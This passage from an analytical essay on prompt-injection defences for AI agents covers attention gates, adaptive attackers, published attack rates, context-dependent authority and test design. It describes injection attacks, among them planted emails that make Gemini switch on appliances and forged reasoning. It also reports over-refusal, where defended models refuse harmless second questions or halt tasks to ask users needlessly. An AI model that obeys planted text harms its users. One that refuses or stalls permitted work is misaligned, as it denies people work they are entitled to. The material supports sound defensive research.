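None of the twelve defences builds the source of text into the network. *Heads of Security* tests one that does, by controlling how much each attention head reads from each source. The software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. If *c*(*i*) is the label of token *i*, each head computes its attention weights as

*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + log σ(*g*[*c*(*i*), *c*(*j*)]) )

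The gate σ(*g*), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the attention weight a token would otherwise receive. Suppose a head would divide its attention equally between the user's request and a planted sentence. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 91% of the attention and the planted sentence 9%. Each head learns its own gates, so a head used for following instructions can give a web page almost no weight while another gives it full weight. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gates add only 46,080 trained parameters, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

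Shilov and colleagues trained the gates with the data and objective of Meta-SecAlign, then trained a separate attacker model against each target. The table gives the success rate of InjecAgent's fixed list and the highest rate any attacker reached.

| Target | Fixed list | Best trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign training | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 0% | 10% |
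| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign training | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0% | 1% |

This is the best evidence so far that a source signal can withstand an adaptive attacker where training alone does not, because the data were the same and only the mechanism differed. The best trained attacker's success rate ranged from 1% to 97% on targets that had all scored perfectly on the fixed list.

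The 10% for the gated gpt-oss-20b is probably too low, though. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning improves only when some of its attempts succeed, and the one trained against this model succeeded on 3.2% of its training attempts. The attacker trained against SecAlign, with an 80.2% success rate in training, did better against the gates than the attacker trained against them.

The gates slowed attackers who had access to the weights but did not stop them. An optimised attack reached a 50% success rate against the gated model on both benchmarks tested, though it needed roughly three times as much computation as it did against the plain or SecAlign-trained version. On AgentDojo, it took about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per example, which a single data-centre processor can perform in minutes.

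The experiments also showed that Meta-SecAlign has serious trouble with prompts that contain more than one question. Standard tests had shown almost no loss of usefulness, but they mostly posed a single question. When the prompt contained five worked examples before the real question, Meta-SecAlign's accuracy on a hard set of exam questions fell to 16%, compared with 56% for the plain Llama model and 55% for the gated one. It often answered one of the examples instead. In three-turn conversations, it sometimes kept answering the first request after the user had moved on to the second.

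Shilov and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the change each method can make. The SecAlign training adjusted 349 million weights and learned a shortcut from narrow data, whereas the gates can only redirect attention. If they are right, segment-specific adaptors may also learn shortcuts, because they have tens of millions of weights and act on every segment. The gates also made the model less capable. On AgentDyn, a more demanding agent benchmark, the gated Llama model completed 18% of harmless tasks, compared with 34% for the plain one. The team also tried ASIDE's rotation on gpt-oss-20b, but the model lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks.

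### Attack rates in deployed models

AI companies now publish injection rates for their own models, usually in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the browser figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's coverage of Anthropic's system cards. The other Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

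| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
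| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure for a model means little without the setting and the number of attempts. Safeguards can also affect the rate more than the model does. They cut it by a factor of about 60 for Opus 4.8 in a browser, so a low rate for a finished product does not show that the model itself can distinguish text on a web page from its user's instructions.

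GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that tool text is the harder problem. Its failure rate was about 75 times higher for indirect injection than for direct injection, although OpenAI used different attacks for the two. TechRepublic notes that these percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Some disclosures are even less informative. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card gave a single robustness score for attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Both companies have since released newer models, so the table describes the models of early and mid-2026.

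Outside tests have found higher attack success rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), published in May, reports that indirect attacks on agents doing legal work succeeded about 58% of the time against GPT-5.4, 56% against Gemini 3 Pro, and between 9.5% and 12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software around the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and newer or more capable models were not consistently safer.

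A low attack success rate in such tests may only mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. In *INFUSE*, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, but GPT-5-Nano also completed only 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. *DTap* similarly explains one open model's fairly low rate by noting that the model often missed the injected text altogether.

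Attacks on deployed products have worked too. Nassi, Cohen and Yair hijacked Google's Gemini assistants with an email or a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about their messages or events, the planted text could make the assistant switch on appliances in the user's home, start a video recording or reveal the user's location. Google introduced mitigations after the researchers reported the problem, and the researchers then lowered their estimate of the risk to between very low and medium. In August 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5, which Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. Opus 5 also had the perfect browser score, so a strong result in one product may not carry over to another.

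### The defenders' reply

Defenders can accept these results and still argue that their work is succeeding, because attacks succeed less often against newer models. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Opus 4.8. On this view, the purpose of a defence is to make attacks difficult enough that most attackers give up, and few security measures of any kind achieve more.

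They can also object that the tests are harsher than real conditions. Pandya and colleagues assumed an attacker with the model's weights and the full text of the conversation, and they concede that this is often unrealistic. Even Gray Swan's contestants could see the conversation before their attack and knew which tool call to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually doesn't know what the user asked or what the agent did in response.

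The search that defeated Meta-SecAlign used only the model's outputs, which an attacker can get by subscribing to the product and practising on a private account. The objection about weights is therefore valid only up to a point, though it does count in favour of any defence whose provider keeps the weights secret. Attacks also carry over between models. The attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 76% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B, which it had not been trained to attack. Having to put in more effort will discourage opportunists, which matters a great deal when most injections on the web are crude. It is less of an obstacle to someone after a company's secret keys, who can send a few hundred more queries.

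### A fair test of segment-specific adaptors

Nobody has tested segment-specific adaptors against adaptive attacks. A fair test would give attackers a full description of the scheme, including the training data, and let them adapt their attacks by search, reinforcement learning and hand. A trained attacker learns little if every attempt fails, so testers should start training some attackers on easier targets, such as the same model without adaptors, and then continue on the defended version.

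Developers may also want to use such an attacker in training. Nasr and colleagues draw on earlier work with image classifiers, where training against attacks helped only if the attacks kept improving during training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to prompt injection and gives the attacker an extra reward for variety so that it does not keep using one trick. The final test then needs a different attacker. *SecPO* (2026) trains a new one for the test and uses examples that the defended model did not see in training.

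One group of attackers should have access to the weights. Their most promising approach may be the one described earlier, searching for wording that the adaptors barely change. Results from this group would matter most for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Testers should also compare separate adaptors with ordinary role tags, a single LoRA on all tokens, one vector per layer, and attention gates, using the same base model, training data and attack budget for each. If the single LoRA did as well as separate adaptors, separating the text by source would have contributed nothing. There would also be little reason to train the 50 million parameters in separate adaptors if attention gates did as well with 46,080.

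The attacks should cover every boundary in the scheme: users trying to override the system prompt, web pages containing commands for the agent, and planted sentences that the model has already copied into its reasoning. Google tests each injection on many conversations, since an attacker rarely knows which one it will end up in. Where possible, a program should check whether the harmful action took place, because Nasr and colleagues found that models used as graders can be fooled.

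Testers should compare the defended model's usefulness with the undefended model's, on prompts unlike the training data. Meta-SecAlign's failures suggest including worked examples and long conversations, and ASIDE's suggest including tool calls. The adaptor for user text also needs its own test, with legitimate requests that sound like documents or attacks.

The results should show how attackers' success rate grows with the number of attempts, and how many scenarios they ever succeeded in. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks succeed in every scenario after a few hundred attempts, or that they succeed immediately in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest. In the second case, a developer could fix the problem by removing a single permission.

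## Is knowing the source of a text enough to decide whether to obey it?

Even if segment-specific adaptors worked perfectly, so that the model could always identify which segment a token came from, it would still have to determine what to do with the text. This is easy for the tomato page, because the user only wanted a summary and the assistant should not follow any instructions on the page, but many ordinary tasks are less clear-cut.

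### When the user hands authority to a document

A parent might ask an assistant to follow the steps in a school's email about swimming lessons. The email is in a tool segment, but the assistant should follow the steps because the user asked it to. A request can also rely on a document the user doesn't mention. In an example from *APEX* (2026), the user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent has to look it up and act on what it finds.

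*ARGUS* (2026) calls such tasks context-dependent. The correct action at step *t* is

*a*ₜ = π(*q*, *C*ₜ)

where *q* is the user's request, *C*ₜ is everything relevant that the agent has read so far, and π is the rule that turns them into an action. An agent that disregarded *C*ₜ would be immune to indirect injection and could not pay Alice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about retrieved documents, which have little value unless they influence the answer.

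Most benchmarks barely test this. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark do, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The table shows how GPT-4o did with several defences.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
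|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Progent (rules on tool access) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (initial plan with later checks) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The two strictest filters removed helpful instructions along with hostile ones. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything, so it could not complete any of the tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on their own context-dependent tasks and also concluded that many had looked effective only because they suppressed text that earlier benchmarks did not require.

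Meta-SecAlign had the best balance between usefulness and security in the AgentDyn tests. It completed 55% of harmless tasks, compared with 10% for the Llama model it is based on, and let through 9% of attacks. As on AgentDojo, much of the gain may reflect how poorly the Llama model uses tools. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) applied a shortened version of the same training to Gemma-4-12B, and the share of AgentDyn tasks it completed fell from 61.7% to 45.6%.

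Dhouib and colleagues also looked at how such models fail. In one task, the user asks for a new password and a tool emails a verification code. The original Gemma reads the code and finishes the job. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to finish without help. The original model completed all seven tasks of this kind, the SecAlign-trained model three, and a model with supervised fine-tuning none. The team chose the tasks to illustrate the failure, so these counts do not show how common it is. The models probably fail because defensive training constantly penalises them for following text in tool results and rarely rewards them for doing so. An adaptor for tool text would learn the same behaviour from the same data, however accurately it labelled the text's source.

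The team's remedy is to have the undefended model invent and solve tool tasks, many of which require it to act on guidance in a tool result. The trainers then plant injections in those results and train a copy of the model to minimise

Σᵢ *D*( *q*ᵢ ∥ *p*(· | *h*′ᵢ) )

Here *q*ᵢ is the original model's set of probabilities for token *i*, given the clean conversation, and *p* is the copy's, given a history *h*′ᵢ that may contain an injection. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The copy therefore learns to continue as if the injection were absent, while still using the genuine guidance next to it. On AgentDyn, this training cut attack success against Gemma from 53.4% to 1.6%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell only slightly, to 60%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the security figure is provisional, but the result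 on usefulness is encouraging. Developers could train segment-specific adaptors with the same objective.

### When authority depends on whether a claim is true

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent handling refunds should take the approval into account only if it is real, but the label on the email is the same whether the approval is real or invented.

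To study such claims, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version said the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other made a neutral request. The user asked the assistant either to reply to the emails or only to summarise them, in which case it should send nothing. When asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 50% of the neutral emails and 54% of those that claimed permission. The SecAlign version replied to 85% and 88%. The false claim made little difference, and the defended model was worse at keeping to what the user had asked for, perhaps partly because it was more ready to use tools.

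One message can also contain several requests that need separate decisions. A colleague's email might ask for the time of a meeting and the guest list, when the user has approved sending only the time. In the same study, authorisation for one request spread to another in up to 65% of cases.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can solve this. For any action the policy sometimes allows, an attacker can invent circumstances that would justify it, and a developer who rejects all such claims will reject the true ones too. The argument applies to an agent that can judge a claim only from the text. But an agent can often check the claim by looking up the approval or asking the department head, which is slower but avoids the dilemma.

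### Trust is not the same as authority

Suppose the user says that 17 × 24 is 398, and a calculator returns 408. The assistant should believe the calculator. But if the calculator's output also contained an order to delete the spreadsheet, the assistant should ignore the order. A source's reliability about facts is separate from its authority to give instructions, which the user has and the calculator doesn't.

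In the online discussion of Ye and colleagues' findings, a researcher argued that roles are overloaded because they are meant to show both where a text came from and how far to trust it. The tool role covers the output of a Python script, which is almost completely reliable, as well as a file by an unknown author. The researcher also noticed that models in some ways seem to rely on tool results more than on what users say. That is sensible when a search contradicts a user's memory of the news, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that tool results have no authority.

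One could give each segment two labels, one for source and one for trust. The objection in the discussion was that almost any tool can occasionally return hostile text, so a cautious developer would mark every tool "untrusted" and gain nothing from the second label. Hostile text is less of a problem with a calculator, whose output an outsider can hardly influence, than with search, email and shared files.

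Parts of a single tool result can also deserve different levels of trust. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a shop's official interface deserves more trust than one in a customer review. A browser tool returns both together, and an adaptor for tool text would process them in the same way. Software could use the page's structure to separate them, but it would need to know which parts of each site outsiders can write.

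### More sources than segments

A coding agent might read a company style guide that asks for four-space indentation, a project file that asks for two, and an add-on that asks for tabs. All three could arrive in the same segment. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can rank instructions like these when the order is set only at run time. Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. A text tag gives each instruction a number, and a rule in the prompt gives priority to the lowest number.

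The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. A single mistake fails a task, and the researchers estimate that about 80% is attainable. The conflicts were open rather than disguised, so these models, from early 2026, were struggling with the ranking itself. Accuracy on coding tasks fell by 7 to 24 points when the tasks went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts. Because the number of conflicts also rose, the extra levels may account for only part of the drop.

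More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's result on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores in which the highest number takes priority, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on coding. Small changes to these scores that kept their order still changed the outcome of at least 8% of coding tasks for five of six models.

Twelve adaptors of the size calculated earlier would have about 200 million weights in total, or 2.5% of an 8-billion-weight model, so storing them would not be a problem. However, training fixes what each adaptor does, while the ranking of sources differs between applications. The adaptors could instead identify the sources and leave the system prompt to rank them. This would stop an attacker from gaining a high rank by typing a tag, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own scheme, but the model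 would still have to apply the ranking correctly. Someone also has to decide the ranking, which the benchmark takes as given.

### Planted text in the model's own words

A recipe page might tell assistants to recommend the author's cookbook, and a model reading it might write itself the note "Recommend the cookbook." The serving software would correctly label the note as generated text, but that label wouldn't show that the instruction came from the page. Agents on long tasks are especially vulnerable because they often replace older text with a summary written by the model, which removes the original page and its tool label from the input.

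A model sometimes has to rely on text it has written and follow the instructions in it. To multiply 17 by 24, it may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and it then has to accept both results and follow its own plan to add them. An agent's to-do list consists entirely of instructions to itself. Developers could train the adaptor for generated text to make the model rely less on what it has written, but general distrust would disrupt this kind of work. Complete trust is also risky. Qwen2.5-72B adopted most of the wrong claims planted in its own reasoning.

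The serving software could help by detecting when the model repeats a run of words from the recipe page and processing the copy with the adaptor for tool text. It would recognise the copy only after several tokens, and would then have to recompute those tokens' keys and values. It would also miss paraphrases. Marking everything the model writes after reading a page as untrusted would be as crippling here as it was for outside monitors.

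A warning in the prompt is unlikely to be enough, which leaves training with the selective penalties described earlier. When Ye and colleagues told models to watch for fabricated reasoning in user messages, the success rate of their forgery attack stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b. The attack often succeeded even after the model had mentioned the warning in its reasoning. Adaptors would label forged reasoning differently from real reasoning, but they would not distinguish a sound plan from one that the model had picked up from a web page.

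### Influence without a command

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two kettles to buy, and a competitor has posted false reviews saying that one kettle's lid leaks. The reviews contain no instruction, and the user wants the assistant to consider reviews. An adaptor can mark them as outside text, but the assistant already has good reason to assume that, and it still needs evidence about whether the lid leaks.

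*ARGUS* classes this kind of manipulation as a context-aware injection, in which the attacker tailors text to the task and aims it at the decision that the surrounding material is meant to support. In the payment example, an attacker who can edit the contact list might replace Alice's account number. The agent would then choose the right tool and amount but send the money to the wrong account. CaMeL's data-flow rules could stop the payment, but they would also stop a payment to the genuine number if it came from the same list.

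Filters have little evidence to use in such cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard on their paired emails, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. An automated attacker that kept adjusting the claimed circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the enthusiastic tone of a product page could make an assistant more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase. In their early tests, text could shift an agent's trust or scepticism, but mentions of cockroaches on food pages did not deter agents from buying.

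### When the user is the problem

Correctly identifying the source of a request does not always settle whether a model should obey it. For example, a café owner might ask for ten glowing reviews of the café, written as if by different customers. The request is correctly labelled as user text, and the system prompt may not mention reviews. Whether the model should help depends on how the owner plans to use the reviews. Writing them as placeholder text for a website design is harmless, but the model should refuse if the owner means to post them as genuine.

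The opposite mistake is to refuse a legitimate user whose request merely looks suspicious. In a training task from Guo and colleagues, the system prompt contains a secret PIN and the user wants a dummy four-digit PIN for testing. A second model rewrites the user's request to sound like an attempt to get the secret PIN. The model being trained should still supply a dummy number.

### Over-refusal in defended systems

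Many defences often flag harmless inputs. In tests by Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, a detector that monitors attention flagged 38.6% of harmless inputs, and Meta's original PromptGuard flagged 92.6%. Their own detector, AEGIS, finds a direction in a model's internal vectors that separates instructions from factual text, then combines the readings from several layers. Its false-alarm rate is 2.9% in the results table but 0.29% in the text. The harmless inputs came from tasks such as correcting grammar and spotting spam, so neither figure shows how AEGIS treats a checkout page's request to log in. AEGIS might well flag that request, since it is built to detect instructions.

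These figures describe filters that screen text before it reaches a model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested models trained to resist prompt attacks. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often each model refused the second.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 4.0% | 90.0% | 34.0% |
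| Mistral | 2.3% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

The defended models refused the first question at most 6% of the time. They had apparently learned that text near the end of a prompt is likely to be an attack. Meta-SecAlign's developers later varied the position of planted instructions because of the same shortcut. Words common in attacks, such as "sudo" and "override", can also cause refusals. The defended models refused up to 15.9% of harmless prompts containing such words, and the commercial filter LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of them.

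A model that ignores planted text too thoroughly can also fail to warn the user about it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked models to summarise emails and report anything suspicious to the user. Neither Llama-3.3-70B nor its SecAlign version obeyed the injections, but the original model reported 89.8% of them and the defended one only 54.6%. The undefended model would serve the user better on this task.

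### Why separation may still be worth having

Supporters of source signals can accept all of these cases and reply that, in most of them, the model still needs to know the source, along with something else. To follow the school's email and ignore an advertisement in another message, the assistant has to know which text is which. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the most sweeping criticism of separating instructions from data, but they concede that it is justified for simple uses such as summarising, translating and answering questions about a document, where the model should follow no instructions in the text. Penman's overlay came close to that behaviour on SEP with almost no loss of usefulness.

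For riskier tasks, separation can be one of several defences. Dhouib and colleagues present their training as an addition to access controls and sandboxes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking "what authority can untrusted content cause to be exercised" and whether that authority has limits. For example, if an assistant can only put items in a shopping basket and the user has to approve the order, a false kettle review can do only limited harm.

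Because the serving software chooses the adaptor, an application could also let users explicitly delegate to a particular text. The parent could press a button marked "follow the steps in this email", and the software would reprocess that email with an adaptor for delegated text. The rest of the inbox would stay labelled as ordinary tool output. Developers would have to train the adaptor to act on steps that serve the parent's request and ignore anything unrelated, such as an order to forward the inbox. Pressing the button would not verify that the school had sent the email.
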